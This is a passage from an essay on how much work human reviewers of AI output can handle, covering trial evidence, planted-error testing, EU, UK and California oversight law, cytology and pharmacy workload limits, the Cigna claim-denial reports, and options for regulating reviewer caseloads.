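Adding human review helps little if reviewers make good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale trial that raises this possibility. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 AI models or no AI. Experienced professionals in the same field graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's $15 payment.

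On tasks that mainly involved analysis and writing, AI raised the average grade from 3.52 to 4.34. But people averaged about 4.35 whether they used the strongest models or the weakest. Merali had the graders assess answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. People therefore seem to have made the strong models' work worse, although they improved on the weak models' work.

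The trial is weaker evidence about supervisors. Participants used a chatbot to do a task, and they weren't given the answer the AI would have produced alone. Some may have got worse answers because they asked for help with only part of the task. They also had no financial reason to aim higher than a 5. If they were split evenly between the models, each model had only about 40 people. The grades measured overall quality, so they don't show whether people removed serious errors while making the writing less polished.

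The finding agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' result that people often do worse than a confident AI. But in other settings, a person who reviews AI work can improve it. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctor went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than those of ChatGPT alone.

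Supervisors can make items worse by rewriting them to their own taste. A company can limit this by asking supervisors to either approve an item or return it with a specific reason. To test whether review is making items worse, the company can have someone grade a sample of items from before and after review, without knowing which version is which. If review makes as many items worse as it makes better, more time for review won't help.

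### Measuring a safe ratio

Where no statutory workload cap settles the matter, an organization can find its own ratio by changing the load and counting planted errors.

1. Collect errors that have escaped in the past, and plant similar ones in realistic items, with a safeguard to stop those items from going out.
2. Assign each supervisor different loads on different days, in random order, so that easy days don't all coincide with light loads.
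3. For each load, record the share of planted errors caught, the sound items sent back, the time spent on each item, and how long items wait.
4. Thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved items, to find the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Planting about 100 errors at each load would measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. If each supervisor received three planted errors a day, one supervisor would need about seven weeks per load, but ten could finish in four days. About 70 errors per load would usually be enough to detect a drop from 75% to 53%, which the basic curve predicts when a supervisor goes from five workers to ten. Detecting a drop of ten points would take almost 400 per load.

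The catch rate depends on which errors are planted. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of planted defects that people fixed varied widely from task to task, so an office that planted only easy errors could wrongly conclude that almost any team size was safe. The office should report the catch rate separately for each important kind of error and avoid using the scores to discipline individuals, which would give supervisors a reason to hunt for planted letters instead of real mistakes.

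The organization then has to weigh the catch rate against the delay. The hypothetical office might get these results, calculated from the basic catch-rate curve and the waiting-time formula:

| Workers | Items a day | Minutes per item | Catch rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 75% | 24 minutes |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 70% | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 72 | 4 | 63% | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 72 | 5 | 70% | Keeps growing |

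One supervisor can cover five workers if the office wants to catch at least 70% of errors and keep the average wait under half an hour. A manager who considered only waiting times would choose six workers and 4 minutes per item, which has the lowest catch rate. At 5 minutes per item, the catch rate is the same for five workers and six, but with six the backlog would keep growing.

That number applies only to the current tool, workers and mix of cases. A new AI model may make fewer errors, but they may be harder to find, so the office should repeat the test with new planted errors before it enlarges the team.

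## What human-in-the-loop rules say about workload

The main European laws on automated decisions do not limit how much work one human reviewer may receive, and neither do two recent sets of rules in California. They specify what a reviewer must understand and be free to do, but leave employers to decide how many items each reviewer gets. Some older American health regulations do set numerical limits, and one of them already covers people who check what a machine has screened.

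### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

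Neither article mentions review time, staffing levels or the number of cases. The only number of reviewers they specify is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, border or asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources.

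A supervisor given 90 seconds to check a file that takes 6 minutes could still argue that the employer had broken the law, because a person so rushed can hardly detect anomalies and "necessary support" could reasonably include time. The employer could reply that lawmakers would have written a caseload limit if they had wanted one.

The provider could also set a limit. Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions allowed 60 reviews a day per person, a deployer that assigned each person 240 would have trouble showing that it complied. However, a provider that advertises savings on staff has little reason to include such a limit.

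No court has had to settle the question, because these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a week beforehand through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
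|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office could therefore use an AI system for several more years before Article 26 applied to its reviewers.

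The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it. The Omnibus also calls on the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could specify how much time is enough. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026.

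According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission confirmed in separate draft guidelines from May 2026 that a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone approve the output.

The most specific official advice on workload comes from the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It covers whether each operator has a maximum workload quota per shift and whether operators are free of other tasks while they review. In flight-simulation experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were much better at noticing failures when monitoring was their only task, which supports keeping reviewers free of other work. The checklist also covers rotation, cool-down periods after demanding decisions, error-detection rates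 and regular injections of simulated anomalies.

The EDPS checklist does not suggest a size for the quota, so an institution could meet this item with a quota of 1,000. EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions and warns that it is not a formal test of compliance. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, similarly recommends a "forced error mode" to test whether people rely too much on a system.

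### Meaningful review under privacy law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a person who has consented can still ask for human intervention.

A decision is no longer solely automated if a human takes a meaningful part in it, so adding a reviewer can free a company from Article 22's restrictions. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, anticipated this and required more than "a token gesture" in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual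 Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data.

This test limits workload indirectly, because assessing all the data takes time. If a file takes 6 minutes to read, nobody can thoroughly assess 240 in a day, since reading them alone would take 24 hours.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review will be, and that daily targets can leave too little time for a well-informed decision. The regulator gives no ideal number of minutes because the time needed depends on the decision. It advises organizations to time reviewers on trial cases before launch, and to ask how many cases each reviewer handles and whether there is a daily minimum. It also recommends "mystery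 shopping", which means deliberately introducing misleading outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The Dutch government announced the resulting guidelines in July 2025, in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

Courts have also looked beyond a reviewer's formal role, but without specifying how long a review must take. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under that ruling, a bank employee's review may carry little legal weight if the employee nearly always follows the score.

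Employers may not realize that their human review falls short of the legal standard. British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", as *Automated decision-making, including profiling* from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, explains. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes that organizations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but their practices suggest that the phrase alone gives employers too little guidance.

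EDPS describes two cases in which workload or targets undermined reviewers' formal powers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt program, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated notices, but many sent them out without proper review because targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

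A cap on each person's workload would have helped in both countries but would not have been enough. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that the Polish advisers also feared punishment for mistakes, because the system recorded every change they made. Even with an hour for each case, an adviser might have left the software's answer unchanged for fear of punishment.

### Two sets of rules in California

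California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

The act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The surrounding law limits how long the insurer can take to answer, generally to five business days for an ordinary request for care and 72 hours for an urgent one. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but they also encourage haste. If requests double and the insurer hires no more doctors, its existing doctors can meet the deadlines only by using any spare time they have or spending less time on each request.

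California's privacy regulator has adopted a more general definition of human involvement, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, the requirement to analyze other information rules out approving everything unread, but the regulator did not specify how long a review must take or how many decisions one person may review.

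### One hundred slides a day

The clearest numerical limit on checking applies to cytotechnologists, who look for abnormal cells on Pap test slides. Like a supervisor of a fairly accurate team, they examine many similar items, few of which contain a serious problem. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Walt Bogdanich exposed laboratories where overworked screeners, some of whom were paid per slide, missed signs of cancer. Congress responded in 1988 by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments.

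The resulting federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. That leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all employers.

The figure of 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. They must also set a limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. A senior screener or pathologist must recheck at least 10% of the cases that screeners judged negative, including some from high-risk patients.

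Screening machines complicated the count. One common system photographs the slide and directs the cytotechnologist to the 22 areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those areas look normal, the review is over. If anything looks suspicious, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide. In 2010 federal regulators clarified how to count this work:

| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as |
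|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine selected | Half a slide |
| The whole slide, without the selected areas first | One slide |
| The selected areas and then the whole slide | One and a half slides |

If a share *r* of the machine-screened slides needs a full examination, each slide counts as 0.5 + *r* on average. The daily maximum is then 100/(0.5 + *r*) slides.

| Share needing a full examination | Maximum slides a day | Average minutes per slide |
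|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 143 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 100 | 4.8 |

This measures load better than a simple count, because it depends on how much the person has to look at. But each decision to examine a whole slide uses up an extra slide of the day's allowance, so a laboratory that wants high output benefits if its staff find fewer things suspicious. A similar rule could tempt a supervisor who reads AI flags to treat fewer of them as suspicious.

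Detection may fall well before a person reaches the maximum of 200 slides a day. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System Leads to Significant Reductions in Screening Accuracy*, Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) studied a few cytotechnologists as they read more machine-screened slides a day, and found that accuracy fell significantly above 100. With so few readers, the size of the drop could depend on the individuals, but its direction matches the evidence from radiologists who read faster.

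A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such machines average no more than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist, with at most seven hours of screening. That average is about a third of the legal maximum of 200 and allows 6 minutes per slide over seven hours. The task force also recommended that a minimum share of slides get a full examination, which counters the temptation to skip it.

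Cytotechnologists also have to pass a regular proficiency test, usually with ten slides in two hours, or 12 minutes per slide. That is two and a half times the average time available at the 100-slide limit. The test can identify someone who can't recognize abnormal cells, but not someone who can recognize them but misses them late in a busy day. Abnormal slides are also far more common in the test than in ordinary work, which should make them easier to find.

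### Ratios for anesthesiologists and pharmacists

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, limits anesthesiologists to directing four operations at once as a condition of payment. It does not ban them from covering a fifth, but an anesthesiologist who does so usually gets a much lower fee for each of the five.

The payment rule limits how many people an anesthesiologist can supervise while billing for this service, and it also lists the supervisor's duties. The anesthesiologist must examine the patient beforehand, plan the anesthesia, take part in its most demanding stages, check on the patient frequently and remain available for emergencies. Auditors can check whether these duties were performed, and a doctor who bills without performing them risks penalties for false claims.

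However, Burns and colleagues found more deaths and complications when one person oversaw three to four operations than when they oversaw one to two, so four is not a proven safe number.

Many American states also limit how many technicians a pharmacist can supervise. Technicians prepare prescriptions, and the pharmacist is responsible for checking them. Some states have raised these limits, and others, such as Idaho, have none. California long allowed a pharmacist working alone in a community pharmacy to supervise only one technician, but a 2025 law raised the limit to three.

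Supporters of looser ratios argue that technicians are better trained than they used to be and that barcode scanners catch many wrong-drug errors. More technicians can also free the pharmacist to give vaccinations and advise patients. Critics worry that pharmacy chains will use the extra technicians to fill more prescriptions without employing more pharmacists.

Both could be right, depending on the number of prescriptions. Suppose a pharmacist spends four hours a day checking 120 prescriptions, or 2 minutes on each. If two more technicians take over other tasks and the number of prescriptions stays the same, the pharmacist may have more time for each check. If the number doubles to 240, the pharmacist has 1 minute for each in the same four hours. A ratio doesn't distinguish between these cases because it is based on the number of technicians, not prescriptions.

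### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected payment claims. Software checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If there was no match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it without opening the patient's file. Former employees described doctors signing off on denials in batches.

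Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 15 doctors. At 6 minutes per claim, the company would have needed about 90 doctors.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting software rather than AI and helped doctors get paid faster for routine services. It added that it reviewed these claims after patients had received treatment, so a rejection did not deny anyone care. Patients could still be billed, as one was for a $350 blood test.

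Cigna's doctors could not have assessed patients individually in an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, so a signature is poor evidence of review. That was far too little time if the claims needed medical judgment. If matching codes really was enough to decide them, the doctors' reviews added almost nothing, and Cigna could have described the decisions as automated. The average alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a reviewer can correctly reject a claim without reading it.

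Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had let software replace the medical judgment their insurance plans promised. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The case concerns the terms of the plans and California's rules on insurers, and a ruling for the patients might not establish how long a doctor must spend on a claim.

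### Whether to require review that catches few errors

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people often cannot. Requiring human oversight then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It can also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who failed to catch its error.

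Robodebt fits this criticism because a formal human check gave claimants little protection from a bad method of calculating debts. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that current AI rules describe what overseers must do but rarely address whether they realistically can. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts part of the argument, advising against putting a system into service if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

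Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. The agency would have to produce its evidence before anyone was harmed, but the research could be slow, and a small town might not be able to afford it for every tool.

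Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. *Better together*, an analysis of the AI Act, identifies two others. Oversight can make a person accountable where the law cannot hold an AI system liable, and can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances into a decision. The paper concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

Holding someone accountable is valuable if they could have acted differently. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* could have looked up the citations, so it was fair to hold them responsible. A clerk who must approve 400 letters a day has much less control. Punishing the clerk for missing an error would do little to change its cause, the decision to assign 400 letters.

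Human review can also help people contest a decision, since someone has to hear the appeal. Appeals direct reviewers' time to cases that somebody believes are wrong, but many people never appeal. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would challenge a denial of one kind of test that it was adding to its system. If only 5% of wrongly denied patients appealed, 95% of the errors would remain even if reviewers corrected every appealed case.

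The best reason to keep a reviewer who misses most errors is that they can stop the system. When an AI tool repeats a mistake in many letters, a reviewer who notices it once can halt the whole batch. In the hypothetical example of ten letters with an outdated income limit, a supervisor with a 20% chance of spotting the mistake in each letter would have an 89% chance of noticing it at least once. But someone needs the authority to stop the work, and a manager must be willing to accept the delay. EDPS therefore recommends that operators be able to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal.

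An office can get these benefits without having one person approve every item. A small team could hear appeals, sample decisions and have the power to suspend the system, while routine items go out without individual review. This would be more honest than approving hundreds of items unread, and would give reviewers more time for each case they examine. But an isolated error in a letter would go uncorrected if nobody sampled the letter or appealed.

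### Four ways to limit workload

A legislature that wanted individual review to catch errors could regulate the number of workers, the time per item, the catch rate or the employer's overall capacity. These rules would have different effects in the hypothetical office, where the supervisor has 360 minutes a day for review and AI doubles each worker's output from 12 items to 24. The catch rates again come from the basic curve, whose values are invented.

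| Rule | Workers allowed before | Workers allowed after | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 workers per supervisor | 5 | 5 | 53% |
| At least 6 minutes per item | 5 | 2 | 75% |
| Catch rate of at least 70% | 6 | 3 | 70% |
| Proof of enough time for 6-minute checks, with a fifth of it spare | 4 | 2 | 75% |

A **fixed ratio** is the easiest rule to understand and inspect, since an inspector only has to count people. It also gives a supervisor a simple reason to refuse more work. But it doesn't account for how AI changes the work. In the example, the office can double its output, let the catch rate fall from 75% to 53%, and still comply with the law. A legislature could keep lowering the ratio as output grew, but a ratio that suited one office would still be wrong for another with longer or harder cases.

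With a **minimum time per item**, the total review time required rises automatically as workers submit more. Software can record how long a file was open, which would have immediately exposed the 1.2-second reviews. But it can't record whether anyone read the file, so a bored supervisor could open a letter, answer email for 6 minutes and then approve the letter.

A fixed minimum time per item would also stop supervisors from spending their time where it helps most. In the earlier example of error-prone AI drafts, requiring 3 minutes for every letter would reduce the catch rate from 61% to 53%, because the supervisor could no longer give the AI drafts extra time. Legislators could instead require an average time per item over the day, as the cytology limit effectively does, but an employer could then meet the average by having supervisors linger over a few items and skim the rest.

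A **tested catch rate** regulates the outcome directly. An employer could use a larger team if better tools or training helped its supervisors find errors faster. But the employer would probably choose the planted errors, and could make them easy to find. A weak team can also pass a fair test by luck. Suppose the law requires a 70% catch rate and a team's true rate is 65%. With 100 planted errors, the team has about a 17% chance of passing. If the employer can run the test three times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 43%.

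An outside body could set the test and count every attempt, as happens with professional exams. It would have to write new errors for each kind of work and update them as AI tools changed, which is much easier for Pap tests than for every letter, contract or block of code. A catch-rate rule also doesn't limit delay. In the table, three workers who each submit 24 items would take up all the supervisor's time at 5 minutes per item, so the queue would keep growing even if the office met the standard.

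A **duty to show capacity** would require the employer to document how many items it expects, how long a proper review takes, how much reviewer time it has and what it will do when the queue gets too long. Green proposes something similar for government agencies, and the Dutch regulator's questions about review time and daily volume would be a good start. The duty can cover letters, medical claims and software without a separate number for each. Unlike the other rules, it also addresses the backlog.

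However, the rest of the plan would depend on the employer's estimate of review time. A company that claimed a letter takes 1 minute to check could show that a supervisor has ample time for 24 workers with 12 items each, even though the supervisor would catch only 23% of the errors. An inspector who received hundreds of such plans might review them as hastily as an overloaded supervisor reviews letters. The estimate would be more reliable if the employer had to support it with results from a planted-error test, although that would bring back the problem of who chooses the errors.

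The cytology rules combine several of these approaches. They set an absolute maximum, require a lower personal limit for screeners whose performance calls for one, and recheck a sample of negative results. This makes it harder for a laboratory to meet the rules while its staff miss abnormal cells. It also requires inspectors, records for each screener and agreement on what an abnormal slide looks like. For most AI-assisted office work, nobody has yet agreed on what reviewers should catch, so the limit of 100 slides is the part of the rules that would transfer least well if a legislature copied it.
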